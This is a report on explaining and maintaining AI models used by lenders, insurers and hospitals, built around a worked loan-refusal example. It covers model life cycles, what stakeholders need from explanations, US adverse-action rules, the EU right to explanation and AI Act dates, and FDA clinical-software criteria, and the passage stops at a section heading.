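# Explaining and maintaining deployed AI models in regulated industries

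## What does it mean to explain and to maintain a deployed AI model?

Banks, insurers and hospitals use AI models to help decide who gets a loan, what an insurance policy costs and which patient a doctor sees first. These organisations have to be able to justify such decisions to the people affected and to regulators. Explaining a model means telling people why it produced a particular output, or how it behaves in general. Maintaining a model means checking that it still works once it is in use, correcting it when it doesn't, and eventually withdrawing it. Both jobs raise the practical question of whether explanations let an organisation understand the decisions made in its name, even as its models change.

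### A refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a model to assess personal loan applications. The model uses two facts about each applicant: whether their debts are high and whether they have a history of late payments. From these it computes the chance that the applicant will default, meaning fail to repay. The lender refuses anyone whose chance of default is 0.20 or higher.

| High debt | Late payments | Predicted chance of default | Decision |
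|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 0.18 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 0.16 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 0.34 | Refuse |

The lender turns down one applicant who has both high debt and late payments. High debt alone adds 0.08 to the chance of default, and late payments alone add 0.06. If the two effects simply added up, this applicant's chance of default would be 0.24. The model gives 0.34, and the extra 0.10 comes from the combination, an effect statisticians call an interaction. Interactions make predictions harder to explain, because the table gives no way to determine how much of the extra 0.10 belongs to the debt and how much to the late payments. Attribution methods, which divide a prediction among the facts behind it, have to use a rule to split it.

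A model turns data about a case into a prediction, a score, a recommendation or a piece of text. Each item of input, such as the applicant's debt, is called a feature. The four probabilities came from training. In training, a program worked through records of past loans, where the lender already knew who had repaid, and adjusted the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the predictions fitted the records.

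Someone at the lender chose the 0.20 cut-off, so studying the model won't reveal the reason for it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes a related distinction in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025). It describes an AI model as the mathematical part, which captures patterns in the training data and needs other software around it before it can do anything. A full account of the refusal therefore has to cover both the model's 0.34 and the lender's 0.20.

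Often one organisation builds the model and another uses it. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, calls them the provider and the deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A lender that buys its model from a software company is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both provider and deployer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, *AI RMF 1.0*, which says that developers often don't know how others will use their system, and that deployers may not realise their particular use carries risks the developer never considered.

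### Why most models cannot be read like the table

The loan table is short enough to read at a glance. With 20 yes-or-no features it would have 1,048,576 rows, and with 1,000 features the number of rows would be 302 digits long. If every feature added a fixed amount to the score regardless of the others, a starting value and a list of 1,000 amounts could replace the whole table, and a clerk could work out any applicant's score by hand. But that list no longer reproduces the model when features interact, so that the effect of debt depends on late payments, the effect of late payments depends on income, and so on through hundreds of features.

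Deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple calculations, are hard to explain. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI in finance for the Bank for International Settlements, attributes this to their large number of parameters and the non-linear way those parameters interact. It also cites a theory that people can follow only about seven rules at a time.

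For some models the obstacle is one of principle. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that four things cannot all hold together: a complex task, good performance, an explanation that people can follow, and complete faithfulness. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did. Suzuki and Wang call it complete when someone could compute the model's output probabilities, as precisely as they like, from the explanation alone. They treat shortness as the least one can ask of an explanation that people are supposed to follow. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality is:

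prediction error + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the task

Prediction error here is the average of −log Q(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the probability the model gave to the correct output y for input x. The error is close to zero when these probabilities are close to 1. Complexity is the average Kolmogorov complexity of y given x, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces y when given x. If the task is complex and the error is small, the explanation has to be long. It also can't be long but regular, because a regular explanation could be stated briefly, and the inequality rules out a brief version.

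The proof matters most for models with long outputs, such as a large language model (LLM), which learns from vast amounts of text and writes text in response to requests. It matters little for the lender, because a borrower either defaults or repays. A program that prints one of two words is always short, so the right-hand side of the inequality becomes very small. The obstacle to reading a big credit model is practical, since it has too many interactions for a person to hold in mind. The theorem does not settle whether a simpler, readable model could predict defaults just as well.

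### Explainable, interpretable, local, global

Explainability and interpretability are often confused. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use explainability for the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, such as why it recommended refusing an application. Interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it reached that recommendation. The loan table has both properties, while a large neural network may be somewhat explainable but hardly interpretable. Both are matters of degree, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept "to a certain extent" as an answer.

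NIST uses the two words in almost the opposite way. In its framework, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation (the "how"), while interpretability concerns what the output means in context (the "why"). Other official bodies also differ in how they define explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that US regulators have defined it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, the OECD defines it by whether the people affected can understand how the outcome came about, and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it by whether someone can understand the model's workings in non-technical terms. Researchers often use the two words interchangeably, which *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, identifies as an obstacle to common ground.

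Differing definitions can cost money. A supplier may promise a bank an "interpretable" model, meaning that the bank's staff can follow its calculations. A risk team working from NIST's framework could take the same promise to mean that the model's outputs will each come with clear reasons. The rest of this report uses these terms as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define them.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation shows why the model made one decision, for example because an applicant's high debt and late payments together put the prediction above the cut-off. A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall, for example that either problem alone raises the risk modestly but both together raise it a lot. Customers mostly want local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators also need global ones. For the loan model, reading one row gives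 a local explanation and reading all four gives a global one. When a model has no readable rows, organisations fall back on post hoc explanations, which a separate method computes afterwards.

### The life of a model

Maintenance can be understood only as part of a model's whole life cycle, which starts well before training. Official accounts divide this cycle in slightly different ways. The EDPS lists nine stages from inception to retirement. OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, which sets out what Canada's financial supervisor will expect of banks and insurers from May 2027, describes a similar sequence.

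The lender first writes down the model's purpose, such as predicting default on personal loans to people living in the country. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) puts this step first because the later choices of data, method and tests all depend on it. The lender then gathers data, which should be accurate and representative of the people who will apply. Representative data are hard to get in lending because the lender knows how a loan turned out only for people it lent to. During development, the builders choose a method, train the model, test it, and document its assumptions and limits.

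Validation is a critical check that a model works for its intended use, usually done by people who did not build it. A validator of the loan model might take past loans that the developers had kept out of training and check whether about 34 in 100 borrowers with both high debt and late payments defaulted. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, validators need technical skill, independence, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. Approval is a separate decision, often made by a committee. Under the Canadian guideline, a committee may approve a model with known weaknesses if there are safeguards to compensate or a stated justification.

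Once the model is in use, differences in how data are defined can affect its results. If the developers counted a payment as late after 30 days and the live system counts it after five, the same applicant can land in a different row. OSFI therefore expects institutions to check that live data are consistent with the data used to build the model. Monitoring, the repeated measurement of a model's inputs, outputs and results, continues for as long as the model is in use. Its main purpose is to detect drift, a change in the incoming data or in how those data relate to outcomes. When monitoring reveals a problem, the lender may retrain the model or alter it in some other way, and the modified model goes back for review. The lender retires the model when it fails badly, when staff override it too often, or when the business no longer needs it, but keeps it for a time as a benchmark or a fallback.

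These steps don't always happen in this order. The Federal Reserve accepts that banks may urgently need to use a model before validation is complete, with tighter limits or closer monitoring in the meantime. Each change to a model can also make earlier explanations out of date. Suppose a lender told an applicant that paying every bill on time would be enough for approval, and the applicant did so. If retraining then moves the "high debt only" row from 0.18 to 0.21, the lender will now refuse that applicant.

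### Four tests of understanding

Checking whether someone understands a model is much harder than checking whether they have received an explanation. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) separates comprehension, or "knowing that", from enabledness, or "knowing how" to do or decide something. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) goes further towards the practical side and proposes treating understanding as a set of abilities, partly because researchers can test an ability but cannot inspect a state of mind. It lists six abilities, from recognising what an output means to being able to design the system.

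An organisation that must answer for a model's decisions most needs to be able to predict its output, notice its errors, say what would change a decision, and know when not to use the model. The first three abilities have close counterparts on Speith and colleagues' list. The fourth draws more on bank supervision. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve ties effective use of a model to a clear understanding of its limitations and warns that even a sound model is risky when used for the wrong purpose.

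Prediction is the simplest to test. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) bases an evaluation method on it: participants study a model's inputs, outputs and explanations, and then have to predict what the model will output. Suppose a loan officer has learned that high debt adds 0.08 and late payments add 0.06, but doesn't know about the interaction. The officer puts the refused applicant at 0.24, while the model gives 0.34. Both scores are above the lender's cut-off, so the officer correctly expects a refusal and the gap in understanding stays hidden. If the lender later raises the cut-off to 0.25, the officer will expect an approval, but the model's score will still lead to a refusal.

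An officer who can predict the model's output perfectly may still miss its mistakes. For example, the late payments might belong to someone else with the same name. In that case the model has worked correctly from a wrong record, and once the lender fixes the record, the predicted chance of default drops from 0.34 to 0.18 and the loan goes through. To catch this error, the officer needs information about the applicant that the model lacks. Errors in the probabilities themselves are harder to detect. If the chance of default is 0.34, about two in three such borrowers repay, so the lender needs many cases to tell whether the estimate is wrong.

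Removing either the high debt or the late payments would change the loan decision. The applicant's score would be 0.16 without the high debt and 0.18 without the late payments. The applicant can pay down the debt but can't undo the late payments.

The model should not be used for applicants with no credit history on file, such as someone who moved to the country last month. They have no recorded debts or late payments, so the model returns 0.10, its best score, just as it would for someone with a clean record. Someone at the lender has to know this and send the application to a person instead.

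Now suppose the lender writes to the refused applicant: "We declined your application because of your high debt and your late payments." The letter is accurate and easy to read, and it will alert the applicant if the late payments aren't theirs. But it doesn't show whether the late payments alone would have led to a refusal, so the applicant can't tell whether paying off the debt would help, and may give up on a loan they could have got. Finding the letter clear doesn't mean the applicant understands the decision well enough to act on it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) does not accept clarity or confidence as sufficient evidence of understanding, and Speith and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people asked to explain everyday objects systematically overrated how well they understood them.

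People can also have these abilities without any explanation. A broker who has watched thousands of applications go through may predict the lender's decisions very well with no idea how the model works. And even the best possible explanation may not give someone all of the abilities. The four-row table is complete and exactly faithful, so anyone who has it can predict every output and say what would change any decision. But it won't help them spot the mistaken identity or the newcomer's empty file, because that requires knowing about the applicants and where the data came from.

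## What do organisations want explanations for?

Whether an explanation succeeds depends on its purpose. The letter to the refused applicant was accurate but gave them little help in getting a loan. It may still have done what the lender wanted, if the lender only needed a record of having given reasons. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) identifies at least five purposes: getting people to accept a system, justifying single decisions, catching faulty reasoning in a live case, improving the model, and helping everyone involved to learn. Regulated organisations also need explanations that satisfy validators and supervisors.

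| Purpose | Who reads the explanation | Their question | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults during development | Data scientists, engineers | Why does the model do badly on these cases? | They fix a fault and the results improve |
| Independent validation | Validators, internal auditors | Does the model work for sound reasons, and where does it fail? | They find the weak spots before the model goes live |
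| Helping staff judge a recommendation | Loan officers, underwriters, doctors | Should I follow the model this time? | They follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong |
| Justifying a decision | The applicant, policyholder or patient | Why did this happen to me, and what can I do? | They can correct an error, contest the decision or change the outcome |
| Showing compliance | Supervisors, external auditors | Did the organisation follow the rules? | They can check the organisation's account against its records |
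| Detecting discrimination | Compliance staff, supervisors | Does the model treat some groups worse without good reason? | They find unjustified differences, or have good grounds to rule them out |
| Winning acceptance | Managers, staff, customers | Can I rely on this? | They use the model |

One person can appear in several rows. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews in which researchers found that stakeholder groups sometimes overlapped. A compliance officer at a small lender may both validate a model and answer a complaint about it, and will need a different explanation for each job.

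### The validator and the applicant

A good explanation for the refused applicant would be "If your debt had been low, we would have approved you." This is true, since their score would then have been 0.16, below the cut-off, and it names the one thing they can change.

That sentence is of little use to a validator, whose job is to question the numbers it relies on. In this model, high debt adds 0.08 to the chance of default for someone who pays on time and 0.18 for someone who pays late. The validator wants to know whether that difference is real. If the lender's records held only 50 borrowers who had high debt and paid late, 17 defaults among them would produce the model's 0.34. Five fewer defaults, which could easily happen by chance, would make the figure 0.24, and there would be no interaction to explain.

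The validator's file would be of equally little use to the applicant, who has no reason to care how 50 other borrowers repaid their loans. The lender may not want to share it either. Martens and colleagues point out that even telling someone they needed an income above $3,000 reveals a threshold the bank may regard as confidential. They also distinguish why the system refused an applicant credit from why the applicant is not creditworthy, two questions that applicants tend to confuse. Late payments can predict default without causing it, so an exact account of the model explains only why the system refused credit.

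In OSFI's *Why the biggest AI challenge may be explaining what it does*, an article about a Canadian forum on AI in finance, David Palmer of the US Federal Reserve Board says that a rigorous independent reviewer might need a different explanation from a consumer who has been refused credit. The article also recommends deciding how much explanation a use requires before choosing a model. A lender that chooses the model first may find that the explanations it can produce satisfy only its engineers.

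### Explanations for engineers

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 of the interviews were with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. They hoped the tools would help them debug models, get through internal audits and answer customers' complaints. They also wanted help with monitoring. One organisation, for example, could already measure how far each feature was drifting, but wanted to know which drifting features mattered to the model's output.

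The other 30 or so people described what their organisations actually did, and the range was much narrower. Engineers and data scientists were the main readers, and they mostly used explanations to check models before deployment. Bhatt and colleagues summarise eight deployed uses, five of which served engineers. The other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none of the eight was for the people the decisions were about.

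Some organisations had tried to give customers explanations. One car insurer wanted to show drivers how it priced others like them, so it used a method that finds the training records with the most influence on a prediction. The method was too slow to use with customers, and it often picked out drivers so unusual that they affected everybody's premium, rather than drivers similar to the customer. Other organisations worried about exposing private data, or found that explanations disagreed with their own experts and didn't want to show them to customers unchecked. Some interviewees said explainability had become a box-ticking exercise.

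These interviews are now seven years old, and most of the organisations in the second group belonged to one non-profit, the Partnership on AI, so the interviews show what interested early adopters were doing. Some researchers still write explanations for engineers, though. The systematic review *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* found that every study it covered aimed its explanations at highly technical readers, even though the tools were meant for clinics.

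### What finance professionals put first

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed people who have to use and defend AI outputs inside financial firms. They held 20 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes between April and November 2025. Ten participants worked at commercial banks (four of them at the same bank), five worked for AI vendors, and the rest worked for consultancies, development banks and an electronic money company. Each participant ranked five priorities for an AI system (accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed) and explained the order.

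Participants treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites. A strategist at one bank said that a client who got an inaccurate answer "would never use the tool again". A participant who certifies AI systems said that a financial system without explainability would not get approval. Several people treated compliance as a "hygiene factor" (the paper's term): they would rule out a system that lacked it but gave no credit for having it. Some of them ranked it low because they took it as given. A low rank could therefore mean "unimportant" or "already settled", and Evite and colleagues sensibly relied on the reasons people gave and ran no statistics on the rankings.

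Ease of understanding mattered later, when colleagues decided whether to use a system at all. For example, one developer's team had built a credit model on unusual features such as app logins and cash machine use. The team showed the business side its SHAP plots, charts that give each feature a share of the prediction. The business side was used to the coefficients of older statistical models and couldn't follow the plots, so the developer translated them by hand, sorting the features by whether their effect was linear, inverse or complex. This made the model easier to discuss, but readers could learn almost nothing about what a feature does from the label "complex".

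Another participant had an LLM reword SHAP values into plain language. A vendor executive warned that such text can read well but have little to do with the input, and insisted on constant manual checks. Cost and speed mattered mostly as limits on what was feasible. One project manager was happy to run a job overnight, while another said nobody would use a tool that took an hour to answer.

Organisations' demand for explanations also depended on whether anyone was asking them for explanations. An executive at another vendor, describing a market with weak regulation, said, "I don't really get the questions." The five priorities are therefore harder to separate than they appear in the ranking, because if a bank wants explanations mainly because its supervisor does, its demand will be counted under compliance.

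Interviews like these are good at uncovering reasons and workarounds that a questionnaire would miss, such as the developer's hand translation, but they can't show how common those reasons are. Evite and colleagues recruited through their own research network, social media and referrals, and most of the institutions were European. The claim that ease of understanding governs adoption rests on what professionals said, since nobody compared the uptake of systems that were easy and hard to understand. People may also be reluctant to mention projects that quietly failed. The study left out refused customers, whose idea of a usable explanation could be quite different.

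### Evidence from surveys and hospitals

Compliance looks much less important in a survey by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026, *Position*) of 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Respondents could name several goals. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to debug models, but only three mentioned compliance. The most likely reason these results differ from those of Evite and colleagues is that this survey was not aimed at regulated firms. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study of people who work with language models, is consistent with that explanation. The interviewees' most common motive was to explain and justify a model's output, and those on finance and medicine projects called explainability a main requirement.

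Larger surveys are better at showing how many firms use explanation methods than why. A firm that calculates which features matter most could be debugging, preparing for an audit or filling in a form. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 81% of the firms using AI had some explanation method in place. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) puts the share at half of 340 firms worldwide. In the Cambridge survey, 56% of regulators put opaque models among their top risks, against 37% of firms, which hints that the pressure for explanations comes from regulators.

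In hospitals, the argument for explanations starts from the clinician's personal responsibility. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports the view that doctors need to check that a tool relies on relevant factors, and that they can't properly discuss a decision with a patient if they don't know what the tool based its output on. It also seems unfair to hold them liable for harm from an output they couldn't examine. These arguments concern what clinicians should have, and the evidence of what they want is patchier. Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026) undertook their review, *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, because it was still unclear how hospital staff perceived such systems. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes one earlier experiment on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which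 clinicians rated an AI's recommendations as more useful, and felt more confident, when the recommendations came with explanations.

There is less evidence about insurers. They made up 19 of the 118 firms in the Bank of England's survey, and the explanations in Bhatt and colleagues' two insurance cases had different purposes, with one helping risk analysts and the other meant for drivers.

### When a persuasive explanation is enough

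Trust and acceptance come up repeatedly in this evidence, and unlike the other purposes, they can be achieved with a false explanation. Suppose the lender's explanation software attributes the refusal to a short time in the current job, which the model doesn't use. An engineer or validator who changes the job length in a test case will see the score stay at 0.34 and know within minutes that something is wrong. The applicant can't run that test, and may stay in a job for two years before applying again and getting the same answer. But a manager deciding whether to adopt the model will probably find the false reason sensible and approve the model.

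Whether a false explanation is enough for compliance depends on how the reviewer checks it. A reviewer who only checks that the file contains an explanation will accept it, but it will fail as soon as somebody tests it against the model.

Helping staff judge a recommendation is a harder case. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that an explanation may not need to be faithful if the user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. A doctor who learns that a tool misses three in ten cases of a certain kind knows when to doubt it, even without knowing how it works. That information still has to be true, but it concerns the tool's record rather than its reasoning. A persuasive story about the tool's reasoning could do harm. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a "white box paradox", in which convincing explanations, even of wrong advice, lead people to trust a system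 too much. The clinicians' high ratings in the sepsis experiment are therefore evidence of acceptance, but they don't show whether the clinicians got better at spotting bad recommendations.

A true explanation may not be enough to detect discrimination. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have got her loan if she had a higher income, had spent ten more years in her job and had asked for less money. This is correct, but the bank leaves out that she would also have got the loan if she were a man.

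Organisations can easily end up judging every explanation by whether it persuades. Many organisations in Bhatt and colleagues' study treated their experts' judgement as the standard, and thought it essential to keep explanations close to expert intuition. Of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 15 checked explanations against expert knowledge, and eight either did not test faithfulness or assumed it. Comparing explanations with expert opinion is useful because a mismatch can lead engineers to a fault in the model. But the model may also have found a pattern the experts didn't expect. In the credit model built on app logins, having a personal loan but no credit card counted against an applicant, which the bank's staff found counter-intuitive. If the developer had picked the explanation that best matched their expectations, that feature would have been the first one left out.

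## What explanations do law and supervisors require?

In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant must tell them what it actually counted against them, even if the reason seems implausible. If the bank with the app-login model refused someone mainly for having a personal loan but no credit card, its letter would have to say so. European data protection law, US medical device law and financial supervision each set a different standard, for different readers.

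### Refused credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending. Since 1976 it has also required lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down, in an adverse action notice. Lenders must also send this notice when they close someone's account, worsen its terms or refuse to raise a credit limit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for their decision. A lender can't simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

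The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, drew on the regulation's official commentary in a policy statement, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to the circular, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. Under the commentary, for example, a lender that scored the age of an applicant's car must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

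However, the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Its letter citing high debt and late payments therefore appears to comply, since it is specific and the model scored both facts. The lender doesn't have to add that low debt alone would have led to approval. Congress wanted these notices to discourage discrimination, help people improve their credit and let them correct mistakes. The letter can help an applicant correct a mistake, but it does less to help them improve their credit.

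Some lenders use models so complex that they can't tell which factors mattered in a decision. The CFPB concluded in the 2022 circular that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons whatever technology they use, so they may not use a complex algorithm that prevents this. In a footnote, the bureau added that lenders must be able to validate post hoc explanations, because these only approximate the model. It warned that validation may be impossible for less interpretable models. Researchers have tested how accurate such explanations are in practice.

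The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) concerned the sample notice in Regulation B, which includes a checklist of common reasons for adverse credit decisions. Ticking the closest reason is not enough if the true one is missing from the list. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, the bureau thought that giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the law, even if the lender used profession to predict future earnings. Similarly, a lender that cuts a credit limit because of where the customer shops would probably have to name the type of shop, since "purchasing history" would be too vague.

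Insurers, landlords and employers have a narrower duty under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Anyone who takes adverse action because of something in a consumer's credit report must notify the consumer. If they used a credit score, they must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, normally no more than four. A lender that has listed those factors must still give its own specific reasons under ECOA, because it may have refused credit for different reasons.

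The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, when it cancelled 67 guidance documents in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The bureau said that it now wanted guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. It complained that many past documents had gone beyond the law but didn't accuse these two of doing so, and it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". Lenders owe the same notices as before because the statute, the regulation and the commentary all remain. The circulars were never binding, and much of their text was quoted from those rules. But lenders and applicants lost the bureau's view on harder cases, such as the profession and the type of shop.

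The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, but not this part. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, in force since 21 July 2026. The main one removes the "effects test", under which a lender could break the law by unintentionally disadvantaging a protected group. The others narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special-purpose credit programmes. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading of ECOA, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

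State attorneys general can act where the bureau does not. In July 2025, two months after the withdrawal, Massachusetts announced a settlement with the lender Earnest Operations (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* contains the allegations, all of which Earnest denies. According to the state, Earnest's models scored applicants on features such as their school's rank and the default rate among its former students. When staff turned someone down, they chose the reasons from a drop-down menu that, at various times, lacked some of these features. If the real reason wasn't on the menu, they picked another one. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee with no insight into the scoring model had to work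 out why it had declined the application.

If the state is right about the menu, even a perfect explanation of the score would have been lost when an employee had to fit it to a fixed list. In the settlement, Earnest agreed to adopt methods to ensure it uses interpretable models for credit decisions, and to make every reason on every notice checkable. ECOA itself doesn't require interpretable models. The settlement binds only Earnest, and no court ruled on the allegations, so it is better evidence of what one enforcer looks for than of what the law requires.

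### The European right to an explanation

In the EU, people can ask for an explanation of the procedure behind an automated decision. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman known as CK. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain. The company told CK that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her, and it sent her a score indicating very good credit standing, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal.

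The company challenged the order, but in 2019 an Austrian court found that CK could not tell from this information how the company had arrived at her score. The city authorities in Vienna, who were supposed to enforce that ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK challenged their decision before an administrative court in Vienna, which appointed an expert. The expert thought the company should disclose its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the law required.

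The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision that significantly affects them is based solely on automated processing. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not sufficient. But a company can't refuse to give an explanation because the process is complex. It must at least tell people enough to understand which of their data it used. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment of CK, the person it had assessed, differed from the favourable one it showed her, it also had to explain the difference.

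The judges reasoned that people must understand the reasons for an automated decision to properly use their GDPR right to contest it. CK can't do that with a formula she can't follow or a phrase such as "equal weighting". The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. For the refused loan applicant, that could be "If your debt had been low, we would have approved you". The American letter can leave this information out.

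Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. Austrian law supported this, because it generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business secret. The judges held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. This could help applicants, who can't test the model themselves, because an authority with access to the protected details is better able to check whether an explanation is true.

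The right covers only decisions without real human involvement. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if the firm that receives the score relies heavily on it. So a scoring company may have to provide an explanation even when another firm rejects the applicant. But if a loan officer really weighs each application and treats the score as one factor among several, the applicant may have no right to an explanation.

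### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act covers some of those cases. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, or triage emergency patients. The deployer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an employee made the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, as the GDPR does for fully automated decisions.

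A lender that bought its model needs information from the provider to explain it. Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. They must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limits and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. Under Article 14, they must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves abnormally, guard against relying on it too much, and overrule or stop it.

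These articles were due to apply to credit and insurance models from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July according to Cooley (2026), postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, including Articles 13 and 14. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. Reed Smith (2026) confirms that the later date applies to medical devices.

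Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendments did not change it. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 also stands. Article 86 therefore formally applies already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A refused applicant therefore probably can't use it before 2 December 2027, though a court could decide otherwise because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

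Many models will be exempt even after that date. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market or in service by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that starts using a credit model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore owe applicants no explanation under the Act for years. It is unclear whether retraining the model on newer loans would count as a significant design change.

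The European Parliament and Council also weakened a duty that dealt more directly with understanding AI. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. It now requires them to take measures to support the development of that literacy, which they can do by offering a course, even if staff learn little from it.

### Can a clinician check the recommendation?

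In US medicine, an explanation can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a piece of software at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
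- It gives its recommendations to health professionals.
- Its maker intends those professionals to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

The FDA reissued its guidance on such software in January 2026. It recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by stating what the software is for, which patients it suits and what data it needs. They should also describe in plain language its logic, the data used to develop it and the results of clinical testing. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts, including any that are missing or unusual. The time available also matters, because a doctor who has to act at once can't review much.

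If a program recommends changing an antibiotic and shows the laboratory result and guideline it applied, the doctor can follow the same steps and see whether they lead to the same drug. A bare risk score from a neural network is harder to review. The doctor can read how the developers trained and tested the network, but can't retrace how a patient's record led to the score.

Software that fails the test can still be sold, but the FDA regulates it as a device according to its risk. Software that reads X-rays is a device because it analyses images, however good its explanations are. The law therefore treats a clinician's ability to check a recommendation as a reason for less regulation, not as a requirement for all medical AI. The test also depends on what the maker intends and makes possible, so the software's legal status doesn't change if a busy doctor accepts every recommendation without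 reading it.

### What financial supervisors expect

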